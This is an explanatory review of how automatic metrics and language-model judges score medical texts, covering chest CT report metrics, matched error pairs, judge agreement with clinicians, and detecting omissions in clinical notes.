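Chest CT reports are longer than X-ray reports and use a wider vocabulary, but researchers often score them with metrics designed for X-ray reports. *CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight metrics on reports from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans. It used seven models to write reports for these scans and ran three tests.

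For the style test, Sharma and colleagues instructed a language model to reword the generated reports without changing their clinical meaning, then scored both versions against the original references. BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore fell by between 1% and 49%, depending on the metric and the model that wrote the report. Changes in RadGraph F1 ranged from a fall of 42% to a rise of 69%. GREEN and CRG were the two most stable metrics. CRG checks which abnormalities a report marks as present.

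These are relative changes, so a small absolute change can look large when the starting score is low. For example, a rise from 0.10 to 0.17 is a 70% increase. Generated CT reports can match their references poorly, and a reworded report may happen to use more of the reference's terms.

For the error test, the same language model planted one, two or "multiple" errors in the reference reports. Sharma and colleagues measured how far each score fell below the score for the reference compared with itself.

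| Metric | One error | Two errors | Multiple errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | −0.08 | −0.13 | −0.61 |
| RadGraph F1 | −0.09 | −0.16 | −0.40 |

BERTScore changed least, falling by only about 0.02 even with multiple errors. This is partly because raw BERTScores rarely spread far, and *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) warns that a metric with a narrow range will show small changes in general. A developer can estimate the practical range by scoring pairs of unrelated reports. If those average 0.80, a fall from 1.00 to 0.98 is a tenth of that range, which is still very little for several errors.

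GREEN's fall of 0.08 for one error may be correct, though it also looks small. If one of a report's twelve findings is significantly wrong, there are eleven matches and one error, so the GREEN score is 11/12, a fall of 0.083. The size of a fall is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many findings the report has. The jump at the last level is also hard to interpret, because "multiple" isn't a fixed number.

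Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently checked the model's edits in either the style test or the error test. The planted errors were mainly wrong sides and reversed negations, so the results may not hold for missing findings or wrong measurements.

The third test compared the metrics with expert ratings on cases where the metrics disagreed. For each of the seven models, Sharma and colleagues put the eight metrics on a common scale and picked the 25 patients whose scores varied most across metrics, which gave 175 reports in total. Two reviewers rated the reports, with a second opinion on ambiguous ones. GREEN's Spearman correlation with the experts was 0.70, RadGraph F1's was 0.53, the four general metrics' were between 0.26 and 0.35, and CRG's was negative. Spearman's correlation usually gives higher values than Kendall's tau.

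CRG was one of the two best metrics on the style test, but it agreed least with experts. Like CheXbert, it compares labels, so most of a report's content, and therefore most rewording, doesn't affect its score. Stability under rewording is a strength only if the score also changes when the report contains errors.

Reviewing the cases where metrics disagree is a good use of experts' time, because those cases show which metric to believe. But the correlations apply only to such cases. If one metric's scores often differ greatly from the rest, as CRG's may, its oddest scores are the most likely to enter the sample. The gap between GREEN and the others could be much smaller on ordinary reports.

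### Building matched pairs

Most of these weaknesses are fairly easy to fix. The most important fix is to make the harmful and harmless versions from the same report, changing about the same number of words in each and keeping everything else identical.

| Aspect | Original | Harmful version | Harmless version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | mildly enlarged heart | severely enlarged heart | slightly enlarged heart |
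| Location | left basilar opacity | right basilar opacity | left basal opacity |
| Size | 3 cm mass | 80 mm mass | 30 mm mass |
| Negation | no pleural effusion | new pleural effusion | without pleural effusion |

For omissions, the harmless version should lose as many words as the harmful one. For example, it could drop "is seen" from "a small pneumothorax is seen". Checking that a fact is gone takes more work in a long visit note because the note may state it twice.

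He et al. measure the size of an edit as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original text into the edited one, divided by the length of the original. A developer can compute this for every harmful and harmless version to check that the two sets of edits match in size, and redo the pairs that differ a lot.

Matched one-word edits test whether a metric responds to changes in meaning, but not whether its score stays stable when a colleague words the same content differently. Testing that requires a separate set of natural rewrites, each placed in its full report. Results for the two sets should be reported separately because a metric can pass one test and fail the other.

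It also helps to plant the error in a differently worded report rather than in a copy of the reference. A developer can use a second radiologist's report on the same scan, or a reworded reference that a clinician has checked. The metric then has to detect the error among ordinary differences in wording, as it would with a real candidate. The result is the drop in score from the unedited report to the edited one.

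Fixed rules or a language model can write the edits, but both have drawbacks. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) describes rules that swap "left" and "right", replace severity terms using a fixed list, or give a report another patient's conclusion. Rules like these leave the rest of the text unchanged, but they can produce nonsense. For example, changing "left ventricle" to "right ventricle" names a different chamber of the heart. A language model writes more natural errors but may also change other details. One solution is to have the model write only the replacement words and let a program insert them.

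Clinicians then need to check the results, preferably without knowing which version is meant to be harmful. *Beyond Scalar Scores* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 4,000 new pairs for training metrics, with one harmful and one harmless edit of each of 2,000 reports. A clinician reviewed 400 pairs and flagged 28 (7%). In some, the clinician disagreed about the severity. Others had no meaningful change, or had a change of style where the label named a clinical aspect. If 7% of the labels in a test set were wrong, even a perfect metric would score only about 93%.

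A small second test by the same researchers shows that pairs can also be too easy. They built 50 pairs from Open-i, another public collection of chest X-rays, whose reports are short and simple. RadFact got all 50 right, although it had tolerated only 56% of the harmless changes on ReEvalMed. The researchers used a different model, GPT-5.5, to write the edits for the Open-i pairs. They left GPT-5.5 out of the comparison because a judge may be unusually good or bad at recognizing errors it wrote itself.

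### Reporting the result

With matched pairs, the simplest summary is how often the harmful version scores below the harmless one. If $H_i$ and $N_i$ are the scores of the harmful and harmless versions of report $i$, and there are $n$ reports, this is

$$A = \frac{\#\{H_i < N_i\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#\{H_i = N_i\}}{n}$$

where # counts the reports that meet the condition. A perfect metric gets 1. BLEU gets 0.5 on the severity example because the two versions always tie. $A$ depends only on order, so a metric with a narrow range suffers no disadvantage. It doesn't show whether the harmless edit also lowered the score, which is why the score of the unedited version belongs next to it.

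Some uses of a metric require a decision on each report, such as whether to hold back a draft because it has a significant error. The developer can then choose a threshold on one set of reports and measure discrimination and robustness on another. Choosing and testing the threshold on the same reports makes a metric look better than it is.

For a metric that is right about 80% of the time, a confidence interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points requires about 60 reports per aspect, and an interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 250. A developer with a limited budget will learn more from testing five aspects with 60 reports each than from testing 30 combinations with ten reports each.

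If several edits come from one report, the interval has to allow for that, usually by bootstrapping whole reports. The researcher draws reports at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeps every edit of each report drawn, and recomputes the result. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Beyond Scalar Scores* reports bootstrap intervals for ReEvalMed, such as 15% to 23% for BLEU's average accuracy. It draws individual pairs instead of whole reports, so these intervals may be somewhat too narrow.

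Comparing two metrics calls for a paired test because both have scored the same texts. In a randomization test, the researcher swaps the two metrics' results on about half of the pairs, chosen at random, recomputes the difference in accuracy, and repeats this thousands of times. If swapping rarely produces a difference as large as the observed one, the observed difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing many metrics also calls for a stricter significance threshold. On ReEvalMed, the better language-model metrics still differed significantly from the weak similarity metrics after such a correction, but several of the top metrics were statistically indistinguishable.

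## Where language-model judges disagree with clinicians

Besides giving a score, a language-model judge can compare a candidate with a reference and copy each span (a run of words) where the two differ, name the aspect and rate how serious the difference is. Suppose the reference is "Small left pleural effusion. The heart is mildly enlarged." and the candidate is "Small right pleural effusion. The heart is slightly enlarged." A good judge would label "right" a significant location error and "slightly" an insignificant difference in severity.

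A judge might instead overlook "right", file it under description, or treat "slightly" as a significant error. A single figure for agreement with clinicians doesn't show which of these happened, and it can also hide a complete failure on individual aspects. Suppose clinicians always rate summaries 4 or 5 for clarity and 1 or 2 for citations. A judge picks at random within the same ranges, so its ratings are unrelated to the clinicians' on either aspect. Pooling the two aspects still gives a correlation of 0.9, because the judge and the clinicians both rate clarity high and citations low.

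### From labeled spans to a verdict

In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu and colleagues tested eight language models as judges on ReEvalMed's 200 harmful and 200 harmless pairs of reports. The judges labeled each span critical (for contradictions within a report), significant or insignificant. With $n_c$, $n_s$ and $n_i$ for the number of spans at each level, the verdict on the whole report is

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{significant} & n_c + n_s > 0 \\ \text{insignificant} & n_c + n_s = 0,\; n_i > 0 \end{cases}$$

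Discrimination, $D$, is the share of harmful pairs with the verdict "significant". Robustness, $R$, is the share of harmless pairs with the verdict "insignificant".

Under this rule, a report fails if the judge raises even one false alarm. If a judge lists $k$ harmless differences and wrongly labels each one significant with probability $q$, independently of the others, the report passes with probability $(1-q)^k$. With $q = 0.1$, the probability of passing is 90% for one difference but only 59% for five.

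The rule also doesn't check that the judge flagged the right words. A judge that missed a reversed negation but flagged a harmless synonym would still get credit for discrimination. For a judge that guesses, $D$ and $R$ would add up to about 100%.

For metrics that return a number, Lu and colleagues used the test pairs to choose the threshold that maximizes the lower of $D$ and $R$. CRIMSON did best by this standard, with 75.0% discrimination and 80.5% robustness. Choosing thresholds this way slightly favors the numeric metrics over the judges, which had no threshold to adjust.

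### Judges that object to harmless changes

The judges worked in either one step or two. In the one-step setup, a judge returned the spans, aspects and severities together. In the two-step setup, it first listed the differences with their aspects, then rated the severity of each difference in a separate call.

| Judge | One step: $D$ | One step: $R$ | Two steps: $D$ | Two steps: $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
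| GPT-5.1 | 98.5 | 42.5 | 95.0 | 69.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 84.0 | 98.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0 | 57.5 | 65.0 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 97.0 | 53.5 | 96.5 | 45.0 |
| LingShu-32B (medical) | 99.5 | 64.0 | 97.5 | 5.5 |
| Hulu-Med-32B (medical) | 100.0 | 23.0 | 96.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5 | 8.0 | 95.5 | 9.0 |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 49.0 | 9.0 | 67.0 | 67.5 |

In one step, seven of the eight judges caught over 90% of the harmful errors, but most of them also flagged a large share of the harmless changes. GPT-5.1 missed only 3 of the 200 harmful errors but accepted only 85 of the 200 harmless changes. Qwen3-8B caught 96.5% of the harmful errors, mostly because it labeled nearly everything significant, and its average across the two measures was 52%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only judge to score above 80% on both measures. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may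 separate harmful from harmless changes differently.

These false alarms matter more in practice than in a balanced test, because most drafts don't contain a significant error. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts do and that the rates above still hold. GPT-5.1 would flag about 98 of the faulty drafts and 518 of the other 900, so about one in six of its flags would be right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flag about 92 and 144, so about two in five would be right. Real drafts also tend to differ from their references in several harmless ways, which gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm.

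Some of these disagreements may not mean the judge is wrong. Radiologists often disagree about which errors are significant, and a second group of clinicians might have labeled some of ReEvalMed's cases differently. This could explain a robustness of 84%, but it is very unlikely to explain one of 8%.

How a developer uses a model can matter as much as which model they choose. Lu and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to run RadFact and FineRadScore, which corrects a candidate line by line and rates the severity of each correction. RadFact scored 80.0% and 56.0%, and FineRadScore scored 86.5% and 68.5%. Across these and the two GPT-5.1 procedures in the table, robustness ranged from 42.5% to 69.5%.

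### Why a separate severity step didn't help

Lu and colleagues added the second step because they suspected that mistakes compounded when a judge found and rated errors in a single answer. The mean across all eight judges rose only from 67% to 68%. Averages rose for three judges, fell for four and stayed the same for one. GPT-5.1's average rose from 70.5% to 82.3%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 87.8% to 74.5%. LingShu-32B, one of the best judges when using one step, tolerated almost no harmless changes when using two steps.

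The design may explain this in several ways. The second step can dismiss differences that the first step listed, but it can't add any that the first step missed. Asking only for differences may also produce a longer list, and a single wrong rating is enough to fail the report. The instructions for rating severity also depend on the aspect named in the first step, so if the judge files a wrong diameter under description, the second step applies the wrong criteria. Some outputs of Gemini 3 Pro and LingShu-32B had no recognizable aspect.

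The judges often assigned errors to the wrong aspect. When judging in two steps, GPT-5.1 used the description label 113 times and Qwen3-Max used the location label 99 times, although ReEvalMed has only 60 pairs for each. The judges rarely identified errors in terminology or the type of scan. ReEvalMed's overlapping definitions probably caused some of this confusion. Still, a developer who tallied a system's errors from these labels would overcount description and location errors and undercount other kinds, even if every verdict on significance was right.

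### Retraining a small judge

Lu and colleagues then tried to teach two small models to distinguish what is significant from what is not. They used 4,000 synthetic pairs generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A clinician had reviewed a sample of these pairs and approved 93% of it.

The model was first fine-tuned on worked examples to produce the right kind of output. Preference training then paired each correct severity label with the opposite one, so that the model learned to prefer the correct label. This step used direct preference optimization, which needs only pairs of better and worse answers.

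| Judge | Training | $D$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, one step | None | 49.0 | 9.0 |
| | Fine-tuning | 60.5 | 93.0 |
| | Fine-tuning and preference training | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, two steps | None | 95.5 | 9.0 |
| | Fine-tuning | 84.0 | 52.0 |
| | Fine-tuning and preference training | 78.5 | 70.5 |

Fine-tuning made MedGemma-4B too tolerant, and preference training then made it less so. Before training, its accuracies added up to only 58%, well below the 100% expected from guessing, probably because many of its answers contained no usable verdict. Part of its improvement may therefore come from learning the output format. Qwen3-8B could already produce a verdict, and training improved its robustness but worsened its discrimination. It missed 9 of the 200 harmful errors before training and 43 after.

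The trained MedGemma-4B almost exactly matches CRIMSON, which also started from MedGemma but learned from 140,000 pairs. Lu and colleagues report that their trained judges surpass medical models with 32 billion parameters, but this depends on the measure. Judging in one step, LingShu-32B has a higher average than the trained MedGemma-4B (81.8% against 77.8%) but is less robust. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also judging in one step, is better on both measures. The small model costs less to run, and a hospital could run it on its own computers. But it misses about a quarter of significant errors, so it couldn't be the only check on a draft.

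These gains may not carry over fully to other reports, because the training data drew on the test set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training pairs from "error specifications", which define each kind of error and describe typical harmful and harmless edits. It had produced these specifications by analyzing ReEvalMed's test pairs. Lu and colleagues prohibited it from reusing or paraphrasing those pairs, so the models didn't see the answers. But the models did learn ReEvalMed's standard for what counts as significant, and were then scored by that standard. The gain should be smaller at a hospital whose radiologists use a different standard.

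The Open-i pairs were built without ReEvalMed's examples, so they are an obvious check on the effect of training. On the harmless half of these pairs, training raised Qwen3-8B's robustness from 76% to 96% and MedGemma-4B's from 92% to 100%. The gains are encouraging, but they amount to five more correct answers out of 25 for Qwen3-8B and two more for MedGemma-4B, on reports that most judges found easy.

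### Judges that fill in clinicians' rating forms

Of the larger studies, Croxford and colleagues' study of patient-record summaries is the most favorable to language-model judges. They had language models score 40 summaries with PDSQI-9 and compared the median of seven runs with the median of seven physicians' scores. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with five worked examples in its prompt, had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians. It took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents per summary, while a physician took ten minutes and cost an estimated $50.

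The way that figure was calculated makes it higher than a direct comparison would. Croxford and colleagues used a form of the intraclass correlation that ignores a constant difference, so a judge that rated everything one point too high could still get 1. The judge's ratings mostly equaled the physicians' or were a point higher. The figure also describes the reliability of an average of two raters, the physicians' median and the judge. The usual conversion to the reliability of a single rater gives about 0.69. Krippendorff's alpha, which penalizes a constant difference, was 0.677.

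The figure also appears to be based on scores pooled across attributes. Its confidence interval, 0.772 to 0.854, is too narrow for 40 pairs of scores and would fit roughly 300. Some of the agreement may therefore arise because some attributes nearly always get high ratings and others nearly always get low ones, as in the example of clarity and citations.

Croxford and colleagues don't give a correlation for each attribute, but they describe how the judges differed. The reasoning model o3-mini's ratings were closer to the physicians' than GPT-4o's on almost every attribute, most clearly on citations, organization and synthesis. For one summary, the physicians' median rating for synthesis was 2. GPT-4o gave it a 5 for grouping medical themes, while o3-mini gave it a 2 because the loosely grouped facts didn't form an integrated picture of the patient. Having several models discuss the ratings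 lowered the correlation to 0.768. In one case, two of them agreed on a 5 for organization where the physicians' median was 3.

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement between model judges and clinicians on each aspect. The Amazon benchmark tests AI agents that talk with simulated patients, book appointments and request prescriptions. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, score each conversation from 1 to 5 on six aspects, and the final score is their average. Eight clinicians scored 75 of the conversations without seeing the models' scores.

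The models' average score was within one point of the clinicians' in 93% of conversations for conversational quality, 88% for task completion, 84% for triage and for workflow, 80% for helpfulness and 79% for safety. With only 75 conversations, these percentages are uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points, which is too much to rank most of the aspects by agreement. On average, the models scored safety 0.95 points lower than the clinicians did, workflow 0.67 lower and triage 0.52 lower, but task completion 0.22 higher.

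Vatanparvar and colleagues consider strictness on safety desirable, since the models are more likely to flag a problem than to miss one. That is reasonable for a first screen. But the benchmark's passing score is 3, so a conversation that clinicians rate 3.5 for safety would fail if the models were stricter by the average amount. A developer comparing aspects might also spend months on a safety problem that clinicians don't see. The scoring rules may contribute to the strictness, because some violations require a score of 1 however well the agent did otherwise. A single false alarm about one of these violations therefore decides the score, as it does under the verdict rule for radiology reports.

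Clinicians scored within one point of each other on 63% to 93% of conversations, depending on the aspect. On triage and helpfulness, the models agreed with the clinicians' average more often than the clinicians agreed with each other. This comparison favors the models, because an average of several clinicians' scores is easier to match than a single clinician's score. Vatanparvar and colleagues also refined the scoring criteria after studying where the models and these clinicians disagreed.

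### The judge that matched on four of eleven criteria

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) is the study least favorable to language-model judges. Five language models and local clinicians answered questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Six Rwandan doctors rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Two doctors rated each answer independently, then discussed any ratings more than a point apart. Five language models rated the same answers, using the same criteria and four examples of human scores.

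Williams and colleagues called a judge equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the individual judges, with equivalence on 4 of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 was harsher than the doctors on eight criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on eight. A weighted average of three judges was equivalent on five criteria, but the weights had been fitted to the same doctors' scores. An equal average of all five judges was equivalent on only one.

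The model judges' ratings agreed more closely with one another than with the doctors' ratings. Kendall's tau averaged 0.51 between two models, 0.37 between two doctors and 0.24 between a model and a doctor. A developer who used a second model to confirm the first one's ratings would therefore have been too confident in them.

Answer length explains part of the difference. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 1.20 for the doctors, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini, although the judges were instructed not to let length influence them. GPT-5 was no more affected by length than the doctors, yet its ratings were still much too harsh. GPT-5's and MedGemma's ratings were also further from the doctors' when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English.

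All the judges failed on demographic bias, giving nearly every answer a perfect score while the doctors saw possible bias in some. The judges did not fail in the same way on understanding of the local context, which seems closely related, so success on one criterion couldn't have predicted success on the other.

### Why some studies are favorable and others aren't

The studies differ in task, models and language, and they also define agreement differently. Croxford and colleagues mainly measured whether a judge ranks texts as doctors do, while Williams and colleagues measured whether its average score matches theirs, so the same judge could do well in the first study and badly in the second. Suppose doctors rate four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4. A judge that rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5 has a perfect intraclass correlation by Croxford and colleagues' formula and is always within one point of the doctors,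 but its average is one point too high and it would fail the Rwandan study's test. A judge that rates them 4, 3, 2 and 1 matches the doctors' average exactly but reverses their ranking.

The choice of texts also affects how closely a judge appears to agree with clinicians. PDSQI-9's test included some intentionally bad summaries, which tends to raise a judge's correlation. ReEvalMed's harmless pairs are deliberately hard, because each contains a real difference that a judge has to recognize as unimportant.

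Narrow questions with few possible answers also seem to help judges agree with clinicians. Williams and colleagues point out that HealthBench reported that GPT-4.1 judged at a human level on all 34 criteria evaluated. HealthBench's criteria are specific to each case, while the Rwandan study asked for ratings of broad qualities. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted AI answers to patients' questions about surgery into four defined categories. It agreed with physicians on 93.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.852.

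A common explanation is that judges do well on objective criteria and badly on subjective ones. *Artificial Authority*, a review of judges in healthcare by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), reports this pattern across several studies. In one, by Diekmann and colleagues, five models matched clinicians' labels 97.6% of the time on whether an answer fits the scientific consensus, but only 48.6% on empathy. But the labels were very uneven, so a judge that always gave the most common label could also score well. Genovese and colleagues warn that high overall agreement can hide failures on rare cases.

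How objective a criterion sounds doesn't reliably predict whether a judge can apply it. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to questions about eye problems, a judge's kappa with a senior ophthalmologist was 0.79 for both accuracy and empathy, but 0.44 for completeness. The ophthalmologist agreed with a resident less than with the judge on accuracy and empathy, but more on completeness.

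A developer has to measure how well the judge agrees with clinicians on each aspect, using clinicians who know the setting and texts like those the judge will score. In *AI Consilium*, a benchmark of second opinions on difficult cases, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) used 110 cases with physicians' ratings to calibrate their judge on each criterion, and evaluated systems on 190 others. For each aspect, it helps to report the average difference from clinicians' scores, the agreement in ranking, and the rates of missed errors and false alarms.

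If a judge is consistently a point too harsh on safety but ranks texts as clinicians do, the developer can calibrate it by adding a point or lowering the passing score. No adjustment can help a judge that gives every answer the same perfect score for demographic bias, because its scores contain no information about which answers the clinicians objected to.

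## Why missing information is hard to detect

Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy during a visit. If the note reads "no known allergies", a judge can compare that sentence with the transcript and find the contradiction. If the note doesn't mention allergies, there is no sentence to compare, so the judge has to list what came up during the visit, look for each item in the note, and decide whether each missing item matters.

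Clinicians who check drafts may also find missing information hard to detect. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a clinician can see a false statement and delete it, but has to remember the visit to notice an omission.

### How often notes leave something out

Researchers often cite a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues for the frequency of omissions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that clinicians in that study annotated 12,999 sentences from notes that language models wrote under 18 set-ups. They found hallucinations (content with no basis in the visit) in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences. They judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or management.

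The hallucination rate is per note sentence and the omission rate is per transcript sentence, so their ratio of 2.3 doesn't show how much more common omissions were. If a note has 25 sentences and its transcript has 100, these rates give about 0.37 hallucinations and 3.45 omissions per note, or roughly nine omissions for every hallucination. Hossain and colleagues obscure this difference by citing both rates as results from the same 13,000 or so generated sentences.

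The study is affiliated with a vendor of note-writing software, but other evidence also suggests that omissions are the more common error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits by human reviewers in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

### Precision and recall

A reference note shows which facts a generated note should contain. In *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023) had annotators extract the facts from each reference note and generated note. They divided the number of correct facts by the total in the generated note to get precision, and by the total in the reference to get recall. They also computed a hallucination rate, which is the share of the generated note's facts that were invented, and an omission rate, which is the share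 of the reference's facts that were missing from the generated note. DocLens's completeness score is a similar recall measure.

Take a reference with ten facts and two candidate notes:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | 6 | 9 |
| Invented facts | 0 | 5 |
| Omitted facts | 4 | 1 |
| Precision | 6/6 = 1.00 | 9/14 = 0.64 |
| Recall | 6/10 = 0.60 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

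F1 is the same for both notes, but precision and recall show that A leaves things out and B makes things up.

The same split appears even in word-overlap metrics. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco et al., 2022), five general practitioners listened to 57 mock consultations, corrected five notes for each, and listed the incorrect statements and omissions. ROUGE-L precision had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the number of incorrect statements and 0.31 with the number of omissions, while ROUGE-L recall had correlations of 0.37 and 0.66 (with the sign flipped so that higher is better).

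These correlations are probably too high, because one of the three references for each note was the GPs' corrected version of that note. The number of sentences in a note had a correlation of 0.52 with incorrect statements, which made it a better predictor of them than ROUGE-L's recall.

Ben Abacha and colleagues found a similar pattern on 54 long notes. The precision of single-word overlap correlated at −0.73 with the hallucination rate and −0.46 with the omission rate, while its recall correlated at −0.39 with hallucinations and −0.84 with omissions. On 400 short notes, BERTScore's recall correlated at −0.71 with omissions but only 0.02 with hallucinations, so it was useless for detecting them.

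The pattern largely disappeared on four larger datasets of note sections, where annotators marked key phrases instead of facts. No metric's correlation with omissions was stronger than −0.30, and the precision versions of word-overlap metrics usually did slightly better than the recall versions. Ben Abacha and colleagues note that the references in this collection began as drafts written by summarization models, which may explain part of the result. Developers still have to test whether a recall score correlates with omissions in their own notes.

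Experts also agree less about omissions than about false statements. In Moramarco and colleagues' study, Krippendorff's alpha between the GPs' counts was 0.54 for incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions. Some GPs wanted thorough notes, while others recorded only the most important facts.

### Errors in the reference notes

Doctors' own notes, which usually serve as references, also leave things out. For each consultation in Moramarco and colleagues' study, GPs checked five notes without knowing that one was the consulting doctor's own. They found an average of 3.9 omissions and 1.3 incorrect statements in the doctors' notes, compared with 6.6 and 3.9 in the generated ones.

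Fox and colleagues later had a language model compare 98 reference notes with their transcripts. Of these, 53 came from the same mock consultations, now a public dataset called PriMock57, and 45 came from ACI-Bench. In every note, the model found at least one discrepancy that could change how a reader understood or managed the patient. PriMock57 notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies and ACI-Bench notes averaged 7.1. Missing facts were the most common kind. Other discrepancies overstated the doctor's certainty, for example when "I think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

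A single model made these judgments using a strict standard, and PriMock57's notes are brief by design, so the 100% figure shouldn't be taken too literally. But the GPs' counts also suggest that omissions are common, and Gupta and colleagues found that all 40 ACI-Bench notes they checked inappropriately left something out.

If the reference and the candidate both leave out an allergy, recall doesn't fall. Adding true information that the reference lacks can even lower precision, as Hossain and colleagues found with a tool that looks for concepts missing from a draft and adds them. A model judge rated 75% of the added claims as supported by the transcript, but precision against the clinicians' notes fell from 26% to 22% because those notes were short and didn't contain most of the additions.

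A reference can also contain facts that no program could get from a recording. The notes in Hossain and colleagues' study came from 45 rehabilitation sessions, where therapists write down things they see or measure, such as how far a patient walks. Five language models voted on whether the transcript supported each of 862 claims in the therapists' notes, and for 475 (55%) the majority vote was no. Drafts by the model Qwen3-235B covered 64% of the supported claims and 17% of the others. Its overall recall of about 38% therefore greatly understates how well it used the conversation.

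### Building notes with a known gap

Fox and colleagues wanted to test judges on omissions without relying on flawed references, so they built their own test notes from transcripts:

1. A language model lists the facts in a transcript without seeing any note, and three model critics check the list.
2. A model uses the list to correct the clinician's note, which gives a clean version.
3. A model finds every place where the clean note states a chosen fact, and the fact is then cut from all of those places or only from the main one.
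4. A panel of models from different families checks the result.

The first step seems reliable. It recovered 646 of the 650 facts that Fox and colleagues had listed for consultations they wrote themselves.

Removing a fact completely was much harder. The panel rejected 55 of 126 attempts (44%), mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. In the clean notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. A researcher who deletes one sentence to create an omission may therefore leave the fact elsewhere in the note, then wrongly penalize a judge for not reporting an omission.

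The main test used 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered statement, and 112 clean notes. Eight simple judges read each note with its transcript. Some were told to check only that the transcript supported the note, and others were told to check for missing information as well. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and judged each note either once or eight times.

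Fox and colleagues first measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below its clean version, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 0.50. The eight judges got 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

In practice, a judge has only one note and no clean version to compare it with. The judge that ranked omissions best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones. A yes-or-no judge instructed to look for missing information flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission and 32.1% of the clean ones, so the instruction mostly increased flagging on both kinds of note. False statements were much easier to detect. On MEDEC, a separate set of texts in which physicians had labeled incorrect statements, the best judge found 51.3% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

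Rewording the prompt, asking repeatedly and having a program search for better prompts didn't solve the problem, but these tests all used one family of models with reasoning turned off and a limit on answer length. Allowing more reasoning raised one judge's paired score for omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A judge from the Gemini family caught about 20% of omissions with a false-alarm rate under 4%. The near-total failure on single notes is therefore partly a result of the set-up, but with either change, judges were still much worse at detecting omissions than false statements.

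People may detect omissions about as well as other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether or not they were omissions. The task was different, so this is only weak evidence against Hossain and colleagues' view that clinicians find omissions harder to spot.

### What recovered detection

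The judges improved when they had to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues tried this in two ways. The first is a pipeline that extracts about 39 facts from the transcript, grades their importance, and checks whether the note contains each one. It flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing. The second is a single prompt that tells a judge to list and check the facts itself, with enough room to reason.

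| Judge | False statements (paired) | Omissions (paired) | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight simple judges | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt costs about 5 cents per note and the pipeline costs 45 cents, but the pipeline identifies which fact is missing. The pipeline is poor at detecting false statements because an invented sentence doesn't reduce the number of facts the note covers, so it needs a second judge to check for them.

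Fox and colleagues gave a simple judge the pipeline's list of facts but still asked for one overall score, and its paired score rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. Judging each fact separately scored 0.79 on the same notes.

How the verdicts were combined mattered just as much. On average, the pipeline found 95.3% of the facts in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission. The difference is small because an omission removes only one fact in about 38. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the share of facts found caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. This supports the suggestion that Gupta and colleagues' omission rates did not match clinicians' complaints because every missing fact counted equally.

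Both methods still miss most omissions. They almost never flagged a note in which the fact was missing from its main place but still appeared elsewhere (0 of 57 for the pipeline and 4 of 57 for the single prompt). The remaining statement was nearly always under a different heading, where a hurried reader might not look, though one could argue that nothing is missing from such a note.

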